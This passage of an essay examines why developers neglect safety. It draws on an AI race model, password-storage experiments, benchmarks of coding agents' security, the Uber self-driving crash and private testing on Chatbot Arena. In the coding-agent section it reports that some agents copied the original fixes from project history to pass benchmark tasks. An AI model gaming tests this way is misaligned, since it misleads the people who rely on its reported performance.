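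The second experiment looks worse for Austin's remedy if one counts shortcuts as a share of all tasks. Students took shortcuts on 26% of their tasks when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and on 36% when 90% were. They were more often honest when a deadline was impossible, but they faced more than twice as many impossible deadlines. In the abstract game, however, the share fell from 30% to 19%.

These results support Austin's explanation of why people take shortcuts more strongly than they support his advice on how to stop them. But support for the explanation is also limited, because the students "cared" about quality only in the sense that they lost money for taking shortcuts. Basten and colleagues also thought the model would fit less well where team members talk to each other constantly, as many programmers now do.

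### A race between organisations

Austin's developers worry about a colleague who appears to meet deadlines, and a company may worry in the same way about a rival that releases first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a year before *Superintelligence*, models this rivalry with teams that have a reason to hurry even though they fear a disaster.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

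- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

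Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, *μ* = 1) both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning goes up by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 points more than losing, because its AI would succeed 80% of the time, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to make the cut, and so does its rival. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

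The chance of disaster is then 50%. Neither team wants this, and both know the odds. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those wins, so it averages 0.25 points. If both had chosen total safety, each would have averaged 0.5. Both would do better under an agreement they could trust or a rule that bound them.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

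| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less to gain from taking risks. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

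In a model of the AI race, Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level no higher than its lead, because a rival that drops all precautions could otherwise overtake it. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.4 against a rival at 0.5, but only 0.1 against a rival at 0.8. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes large risks because it has little other hope of winning. A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rival's has neither of these reasons to neglect safety.

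This is awkward for AI companies, because the benchmark scores they publish let rivals see how close they are. Secrecy might reduce this problem, but Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that it can also undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### Does safety always cost speed?

Under the rule *c* − *s*, any safety slows a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that systems may need to be safe in some respects to work in the real world at all. For example, the delivery robot from the previous section would deliver few parcels if it kept driving into walls.

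One objection is that developers can't neglect safety entirely, because a product with too many faults won't work. Suppose that, for this reason, skipping the first 0.3 of safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, doesn't make a team faster. Five bitter rivals that know nothing about any team's capabilities would then choose a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 70%. With only two such teams, nothing would change, since they were already choosing 0.5 and cutting safety below that would still make them faster. The objection is therefore correct about faults that stop a product from working. It applies less to a robot that hits somebody once in 50,000 trips, because a team can win the race without fixing that.

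Safety might also slow development, but by less than the model assumes. If each unit of safety takes only half a unit off the score, the results are the same as if *μ* had doubled. The chance of disaster for two bitter rivals falls from 50% to zero if they know nothing about capabilities, from 67% to 33% if each knows its own, and from 67% to 42% if both know everything. Safety methods that slow development less could therefore greatly reduce the risk even if the rivals remain just as hostile. If safety also helps sales, as some people argue, its net disadvantage would be smaller still.

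Armstrong and colleagues also thought people could do little to change *μ*, which reflects how much a technology rewards risk-taking, but could choose to research approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

The model assumes one race with a single winner, and teams that know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real companies release one system after another, can copy each other, and may misjudge the risk in either direction. So the percentages are not forecasts, but the model does show that teams can end up in danger without malice or ignorance.

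### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other online for money, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

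Unsafe moves put the player's own winnings at risk. In one version of the game, a winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 60% chance of losing everything earned in the race, and a winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds had a 30% chance. In other versions, the maximum risk was 10% or 90%. The experimenters recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both were wrong. They expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time in both versions. In a 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. The researchers also predicted that people's general willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose unsafe development, but they found no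 such effect.

The level of risk may have mattered so little because, in all three versions of the game, a single unsafe move earns many more points than playing safe if the opponent doesn't respond. If both players make only safe moves for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe move against an opponent who makes none wins the whole prize and can expect about 109 points if the maximum risk is 10%, 103 if it is 60% and 99 if it is 90%.

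The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. When both players had just made a safe move, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, being one step behind would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to 57%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the calculation (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose the unsafe option again. Position also partly reflects earlier choices, since unsafe moves put a player ahead.

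Players responded more strongly to what the opponent had just done. Among players whose own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. But in the preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warned that these associations do not prove that one move caused the next.

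The experiment is weak evidence about companies. Every participant had a competitor, so we can't tell how people would have behaved without one. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, while an unsafe AI system may harm people who had no part in building it. A company also has regulators, a reputation, and staff who can object. The experiment does add some evidence to the race model that people match a rival's risks, which could lead two teams to gradually lower their safety level from 0.8 to 0.5.

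### What experts expect from competition

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build and use AI for economic or strategic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

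The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the dangerous capabilities of AI systems and among the highest of the 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if governments and organisations carried on as usual. They put the chance at 10% or less if practical safety measures were in place.

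These are averages of personal judgements, and many of the experts also helped write the paper. The survey's definition of the risk includes the link between racing and unsafe releases, so the experts were estimating how much harm the link might do, and their answers cannot confirm that it exists. The definition also covers both companies and states, so the figures don't show which kind of race worried the experts more.

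In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argued that if the United States tries to reach human-level AI first, it risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They also wrote that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although American politicians and executives often describe a race as already under way. Mistakenly believing in a race could be dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals chooses total safety. If it wrongly believed that it had one bitter rival, with *μ* = 1 and both capabilities unknown, it would lower its safety level to 0.5 and accept a 50% chance of disaster.

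## What do programmers do when asked only for working code?

Developers sometimes neglect safety because nobody has asked for it and the program runs well without it. This can happen even when they have no rival to beat or bonus to earn.

The second step in Bostrom's argument is that developers in a hurry choose the easier goal. A direct test would give AI developers the same job and ask only some of them for a safe result. Researchers have done something similar with ordinary software, where security can stand in for safety because a program can appear to work without either. For example, a website that stores its users' passwords as readable text logs people in just as well as one that protects them, and the flaw may go unnoticed until someone steals the passwords.

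### Forty students and a registration page

Websites usually protect a password with a hash function, which turns it into a string of characters that is very hard to turn back into the password. The site stores only the string, and at each login it hashes what the user typed and compares the two. A careful programmer also adds random characters, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different strings. Repeating the hash a thousand times or more slows down a thief who is trying out guesses. With ready-made libraries, a programmer can do all this in a few lines of code.

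Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a working day to write the code that registers new users on a social network. All of them could search the internet. The researchers told ten students that the study was about password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. They told the other ten that it was about how easy certain Java tools are to use, and didn't mention security. Half of each group used Spring, a software framework with a tool for protecting passwords, and the other half used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which leaves that job to the programmer.

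None of the ten students who had heard nothing about security protected the passwords. Seven of the other ten protected them to some extent, and four of those seven met normal industry practice.

A year later, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) enlarged the sample to 40 by keeping 18 of these students and adding 22. The students who received no security instruction, now 20 of them, again all left the passwords unprotected, while 12 of the 20 who received one protected them. Only two of the first group tried, and both gave up. The instruction doesn't seem to have made students less likely to produce a working registration page, since 13 in each group did. With groups this small, though, a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed.

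Ignorance explains less of this than one might expect. In the 2017 study, all five students who used Spring without a security instruction stored the passwords in plain text, though they could all explain hashing in some depth when interviewed. One student who did have the instruction couldn't explain hashing correctly, but he stored the passwords to a good standard because Spring handled the storage for him (the rest of his page failed). In an earlier pilot, some students added secure storage only after they had finished the task and opened a questionnaire that mentioned it.

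The students with no security instruction also had time left. They spent between two and six and a half hours of the eight-hour session on the code.

Of the 20 students in the larger study who had not been asked for security, eight said afterwards that they hadn't known hashing and salting were important for stored passwords. Three said they cared more about making the page work, two said security wasn't part of the task, and three had known it was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out. Two wrongly believed their passwords were secure, and the last two were the ones who had tried and failed. Naiakshina and colleagues warned that some of these answers may be false. Students who had never thought of security might be too embarrassed to admit it, and others might claim they hadn't thought of it to avoid explaining why they left it out.

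One student in the 2017 study left the passwords unprotected even though the instructions asked for security. When asked why, he said, "I'm lazy." He comes closest to Bostrom's indifferent programmer. Most of the others seem to have cared about the task as they understood it, which didn't include security.

Several students also said that they would have done better work for a real company, or that a supervisor or security expert there would have asked for protection and checked it. This was a reasonable objection to the experiment, because a student's mistake would not have harmed any real user.

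### Freelancers who thought the job was real

To answer the objection, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photographs. They wrote to developers on Freelancer.com, said the company had just lost its programmer, and offered either €100 or €200 for the registration page. Some of the offers asked for secure password storage, and the rest didn't mention it. They hired 49 people, and 43 ended up in the study. They left one of the 43 out of the statistics because he had guessed the job was research.

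This table gives the number of people in each group whose first submission had at least some protection:

| Group | Asked for secure storage | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers paid €100 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| Freelancers paid €200 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

Thirteen of the 21 freelancers given the instruction protected the passwords at the first attempt, compared with four of the 21 who weren't. The difference is statistically significant. It also answers most of the objection, because people who believed they had a paying client and real users behaved much like students in a laboratory.

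The standard for success was also generous. Any hash counted, including MD5, an old function so quick to compute that a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses. Only five of the 21 solutions written with the instruction met industry practice, and only two of the 21 written without it. Some freelancers used Base64, which rewrites text in another set of characters that anyone can convert back, though one of them said it was very tough to decrypt.

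When submitted code left passwords readable, the researchers asked, as a client might, whether the freelancer could store them securely. They asked 18 freelancers this, and 12 then used a hash. Adding some form of protection took a median of just over three hours. One freelancer called it a piece of cake and finished in ten minutes, although he used MD5 with no salt. Another asked for a larger budget first.

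Higher pay made less difference than asking for security. Eleven of the 22 better-paid freelancers protected the passwords at the first attempt, compared with six of the 20 on the lower fee, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample (p = 0.22). The fee was fixed in advance, so the study did not test the effect of a bonus for speed, the kind of pay that worried Holmstrom and Milgrom.

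Pay had a clearer effect on whether developers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, only 11 of 31 developers accepted it at €100, compared with 14 of 20 at €200. When the offer didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted €100. A client with a small budget may therefore find it easier to hire someone by leaving security out of the job description, and the page they get will appear to work just as well.

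The interviews and questionnaires also give a reason to distrust what developers say about their own habits. Thirty freelancers claimed that they store passwords securely even when nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had just submitted a first version that didn't store passwords securely.

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), the last study in the series, recruited 36 developers who worked for companies. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students did, and chose better settings for the hash than either students or freelancers. But an instruction to store passwords securely still made a significant difference, as did having a framework with a built-in tool. Professional experience seems to improve security, but developers who have it still need to be asked for secure code.

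### Does a deadline make it worse?

One pilot for the Bonn experiments tested time pressure by accident. The researchers told seven students to expect four to five hours of work, with a maximum of eight. Students who overran the estimate became frustrated and gave up, leaving code that was neither working nor secure, and the interviews suggested that timing was a major cause. The researchers threw out these results. For the main study they announced eight hours, but they also raised the pay and clarified the instructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

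Research on software projects in general is more mixed. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower-quality work under time pressure. This roughly fits the idea that people in a hurry keep the visible part of the job and cut the rest. The review also found conflicting results and some evidence that the effect depends on how much the developers know.

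In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, Nan and Harter (2009) studied projects at a large international technology firm. They expected a U-shaped pattern, in which moderate pressure makes a team quicker and severe pressure makes it slower again. Projects with tighter budgets did take less time and effort up to a point, and more beyond it. Tight schedules did not show the same effect, and Nan and Harter suspected that clients' involvement had cancelled out the potential benefit.

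So moderate pressure can reduce the time and effort a project takes. But Nan and Harter held the quality of the software constant in their calculations, so their result doesn't rule out that teams under pressure let quality slip. Quality in such studies also usually means faults that somebody found, and a readable list of passwords can sit in a working product for years before anyone finds it.

Austin's model, in which developers take shortcuts to avoid looking late, would predict harm mainly where others can't see the shortcut. But the students who weren't told to make their code secure left out this kind of unseen work even with hours to spare, so a deadline can make neglect more likely but isn't necessary for it.

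### When an AI agent writes the code

More and more programmers describe what they want and let an AI agent write the code. An agent here is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running programs. Some people accept the result with little or no review, which is called vibe coding. They are much like the client on Freelancer.com, because they can see whether a feature works but many couldn't judge its security.

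Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark of 186 programming tasks from open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a security flaw and someone later repaired. The researchers went back to the version before the repair, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it had the flaw. They counted a solution as secure only if it also worked, because even an empty file has no security flaws.

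The agent that produced working code most often, SWE-agent running the model Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57.0% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four out of five working solutions had the flaw. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model the researchers tried produced code that was both working and secure for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

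One task involved the function that Django, a popular tool for building websites, uses to check a password against its stored hash. If an account has no usable password, a careful version still does the work of a password check, so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version returned the right answer immediately, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed and then target those people with fraudulent emails or stolen passwords.

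Security instructions helped the agents less than the Bonn study might suggest. All the agents had a general reminder to consider security, much like the students who were asked for secure storage. Zhao and colleagues then told SWE-agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid in each task. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, about six more tasks out of 186, while the share that worked fell slightly, to 55.4%.

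In another version, the agent got a list of weaknesses and had to pick the relevant ones before it started. It picked about seven per task, when most tasks had only one, and still often missed the right one. This helped security about as much as naming the weakness, but the share of solutions that worked fell to 50.0%. Some code that had been working and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and lost track of what the feature was for.

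The models in that experiment are now old. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has run newer ones on tasks from the same benchmark. The March figures below are from its *Is AI Coding Safe?*, and the April figure is from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | Zhao and colleagues |
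| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | Endor Labs, March 2026 |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% | Endor Labs, March 2026 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | Endor Labs, March 2026 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | Endor Labs, April 2026 |

The two groups of figures are not strictly comparable, because Endor Labs changed the scoring and used a slightly different set of tasks. As a rough comparison, the share of tasks for which the best agents wrote working code rose from a little over half to about 85%, and the best result for code that was also secure doubled to 24%. Among working solutions, the secure share was 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28% for GPT-5.5. It was only 9% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at writing working code, so security evidently doesn't improve at the same rate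 as the ability to make code work.

They can improve together, however. In September 2026, Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* reported that Anthropic's newest model ranked first on both measures.

These scores warrant some caution because Endor Labs has a commercial interest in insecure code and has had to correct its own results. Some agents searched a project's history for the original repair and copied it, and others seemed to remember the repair from training. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* reported that such cheating and some scoring errors had inflated several results, including those of Claude Opus 4.8. The gap between function and security remained after the corrections. If anything, copied repairs would make agents look more secure than they are on new work.

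The figures also don't show that AI agents are more careless than people. Every task in the benchmark is one that a human programmer got wrong, so the original human code would score 0% for security. This selection also makes the tasks harder than ordinary programming, so the rate of flaws in everyday AI-written code may be much lower. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues complained that earlier benchmarks made a fair comparison between humans and agents impossible. They built 105 tasks in C and C++ that recreate the situations in which people had introduced flaws.

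A smaller test suggests that tools matter as much for AI agents as they did for the students. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) had two agents build the same web application from a list of features that didn't specify security settings, then tried 33 attacks on the finished code. The overall scores mostly reflected the underlying software framework, much as Spring had protected the student who couldn't explain hashing. The test covered only 12 sessions, so the result is tentative.

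### From passwords to goals

Password storage is an easy case because experts know a good method and it takes little effort to use. Neither may be true of specifying a safe goal for an AI system. Researchers who tried to define a good reward for driving could not say exactly how to measure passenger comfort, and no software library would have done it for them.

I expect fewer people at AI companies to forget safety altogether. Many of the students left the protection out because it hadn't crossed their minds, but a three-month job with its own staff and budget is hard to overlook. People at AI companies also hear about safety far more often than a student building a registration page. One could still argue that neglect will be worse in AI, because people who leave out a protection that takes three hours seem even less likely to spend three months on one that may not work.

 

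Programmers who know about a risk may still fail to connect it with the task in front of them. The students who used Spring could explain hashing but still left the passwords readable. Similarly, an engineer who understands reward hacking might write a quick program to grade a model's answers without thinking of it as safety work. None of these experiments measured how often that happens at AI companies.

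Asking programmers to store passwords securely worked as well as it did because a known solution exists. The same request about an AI system's goal would leave most of the work still to do. An instruction can correct an oversight but not a lack of skill, so the coding agents may be the better comparison. SWE-agent usually failed to avoid a flaw even when told its type.

The password studies support Bostrom's account of what developers do more than his account of why they do it. As he would predict, programmers who weren't asked for security mostly delivered the version that took less work. But they had no audience to impress, many had time left over, and few seemed indifferent to the result.

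Even the developers who tried to store passwords securely often misjudged how well they had done. One freelancer said his passwords were "almost impossible to compromise" while recommending MD5. The researchers could mark such work down because they had a seven-point scale for secure password storage, based on published standards. There is no agreed scale for judging whether an AI system's goal is safe, so a developer who is equally sure that it is safe is harder to correct.

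## How does the need to impress shape a system?

Bostrom's programmer had an audience to impress, unlike the students and freelancers who left passwords readable. An audience usually sees a short sample of a system's behaviour, and the developer often chooses it. The developer then works on what the audience will see, gives less attention to other behaviour, and may leave it unspecified.

### Early AI programs

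AI researchers were already criticising each other in the 1970s for making programs seem better than they were. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) mocked several habits that had this effect. One, as the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's later recounted, was using "wishful mnemonics", which name parts of a program after what the programmer hopes they do. If a program's main loop is called UNDERSTAND, a few good answers look like evidence of understanding. McDermott suggested giving the loop a name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

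He also made fun of researchers who find the faults in version I of a program and then behave as though they had written version II. Such a researcher can show version I to an audience, admit its faults and move on to another project without fixing them.

In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) looked back on his training in AI, a field where an idea had to become a program that "worked". A program could meet this standard by working on a handful of examples, usually picked by its author. Agre did not mean to portray AI researchers as conspirators or fools. McDermott likewise thought most of them were responsible people who knew the pitfalls, and he admitted making the mistakes he criticized. Neither man's criticism depends on developers being indifferent, as Bostrom's programmer is.

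### Twenty trips in front of visitors

The delivery robot from earlier shows how tuning for an audience can make a system more dangerous. Suppose its camera sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person, so the robot stops needlessly on one trip in 50. Visitors who watch 20 trips have a 33% chance of seeing this. The developer then makes the robot less sensitive, so it stops needlessly on only one trip in 1,000, and that chance falls to 2%.

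The less sensitive robot also fails to notice one real person in ten. If somebody steps in front of it once in 5,000 trips, it will hit a person about once in 50,000. The chance that the visitors will see this happen is 0.04%. They would see a smoother robot and have good reason to be impressed.

The developer may not have meant to trade safety for appearance, since false stops are a real fault and reducing them is useful. But false stops appear in the demonstration, while cases where the system misses a person almost never do, so the developer can easily go too far in reducing false stops.

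### The Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a U.S. federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

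The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 350 feet away.

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its past positions. For example, it predicted by default that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Uber had not programmed it to predict by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road. It could still predict this from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object.

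| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
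| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, which Uber defined as an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the car didn't warn the operator when that second began. If the car could still avoid the crash afterwards, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

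Uber told the NTSB that it added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. It also limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Passengers feel a rapid increase as a jerk.

That limit mattered a good deal. The car travelled about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Going by the speeds that the NTSB published, immediate braking within both limits would have reduced this only to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the build-up to 20. With the same maximum deceleration, the car would then have hit her at about 23 mph. (These are rough calculations that ignore any delay in the brakes.)

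The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on, assuming that the system's sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

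Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which commands would take priority. Volvo's system stayed on when Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash. So the problem was real, but Uber could have solved it before the crash or kept its cars off public roads until it had.

Neither braking system could stop the car, so preventing a crash depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the second job simpler and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

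The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The NTSB's evidence shows neglect in both specification and testing, which discussions of this topic often treat as one duty. The specification was at fault in how the software handled pedestrians, and the testing lacked supervision. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The revised software could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and it kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation,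 it braked more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the crash.

### The chief executive's ride

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* relayed a New York Times report that staff hoped to impress him with a test ride planned for April 2018. The cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the backup driver. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had reported over 5,500 miles in California. The account of the planned demonstration comes from journalists, who relied heavily on unnamed employees, and the NTSB's findings do not mention it.

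A November 2018 Business Insider investigation drew on internal Uber documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It reported that in November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of the year. According to Fleet Management Weekly, this term referred to a measure of how smooth a ride was, with less focus on safety. Two days after the document was sent, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the self-driving car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. A few weeks later, they restored some of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

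Business Insider reported that Uber turned off the emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi. The engineers gave a different reason in their email, writing that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. The NTSB's figures make this concern plausible. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, although rear-end crashes can also happen without hard braking.

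The email was sent two days after the document, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one. The limit on bad experiences was for the year-end demonstration, not for Khosrowshahi's ride. One engineer blamed poor communication, saying that a team might not know another team had disabled a feature. Khosrowshahi may also have needed less persuading than his staff feared. ABC15, again relaying the New York Times, reported that a briefing in Pittsburgh that spring had impressed him and other executives.

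The decision to reduce sudden braking may have served both safety and the demonstration, since it would make the car less likely to be hit from behind and less likely to upset a passenger. An engineer could support it for safety and a manager for the demonstration, and neither would have to admit to giving up one for the other. This is more believable than a team knowingly putting a pleasant ride ahead of a pedestrian's life, and it would be harder for a manager to notice.

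There is firmer evidence that Uber rewarded the wrong things. In its own safety report, quoted by Business Insider, Uber said that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers judge a car by how far it drives without human help, for example, a safety driver may hesitate to take over. Several employees also said that some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that it had paid such bonuses to only a few people and had since ended them. Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about incentives of this kind.

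### Choosing which model to show

AI companies now show their models to a much larger audience on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. The voters choose the questions, which removes one weakness of an ordinary demonstration.

The company can still choose which model to show them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which used a random sample of the site's contests, found that companies could test several private versions of a model at once without having to release them or reveal whose they were. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard, and described its counts as very conservative because they left out the site's specialised leaderboards. Another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images brought Meta's total to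 43.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 versions, as Meta did, and chance in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points above their true score. With two versions, the gain is about 6 points. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means voters prefer a model about 53% of the time instead of 50%. That can move the model up several places when the scores are close.

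A company could remove this advantage by having its chosen model scored again with new votes, but the effect of tuning would remain. If the 27 versions differ in tone, length or layout, the winner is likely to be the one whose answers people prefer at a glance. A voter who asks for medical advice can easily tell which answer is friendlier, even if they don't know which is correct.

The researchers also noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top of the leaderboard on March 4, 2025. They showed in simulations that private testing could produce such rapid changes. The March 4 change is weaker evidence than their count of private versions, because two models with similar scores can swap places by chance. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

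Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but the version that earned a high score on the Arena was a different, experimental one tuned for conversation. Although Meta had labelled it as experimental, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version ranked much lower when the Arena tested it.

This shows that a company will work to raise a score that people pay attention to, and that the score may be for a system nobody outside the company can use. It does not show that either version was unsafe. The votes also contain little information about harm that voters cannot see in the answer.

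### The GPT-4o update

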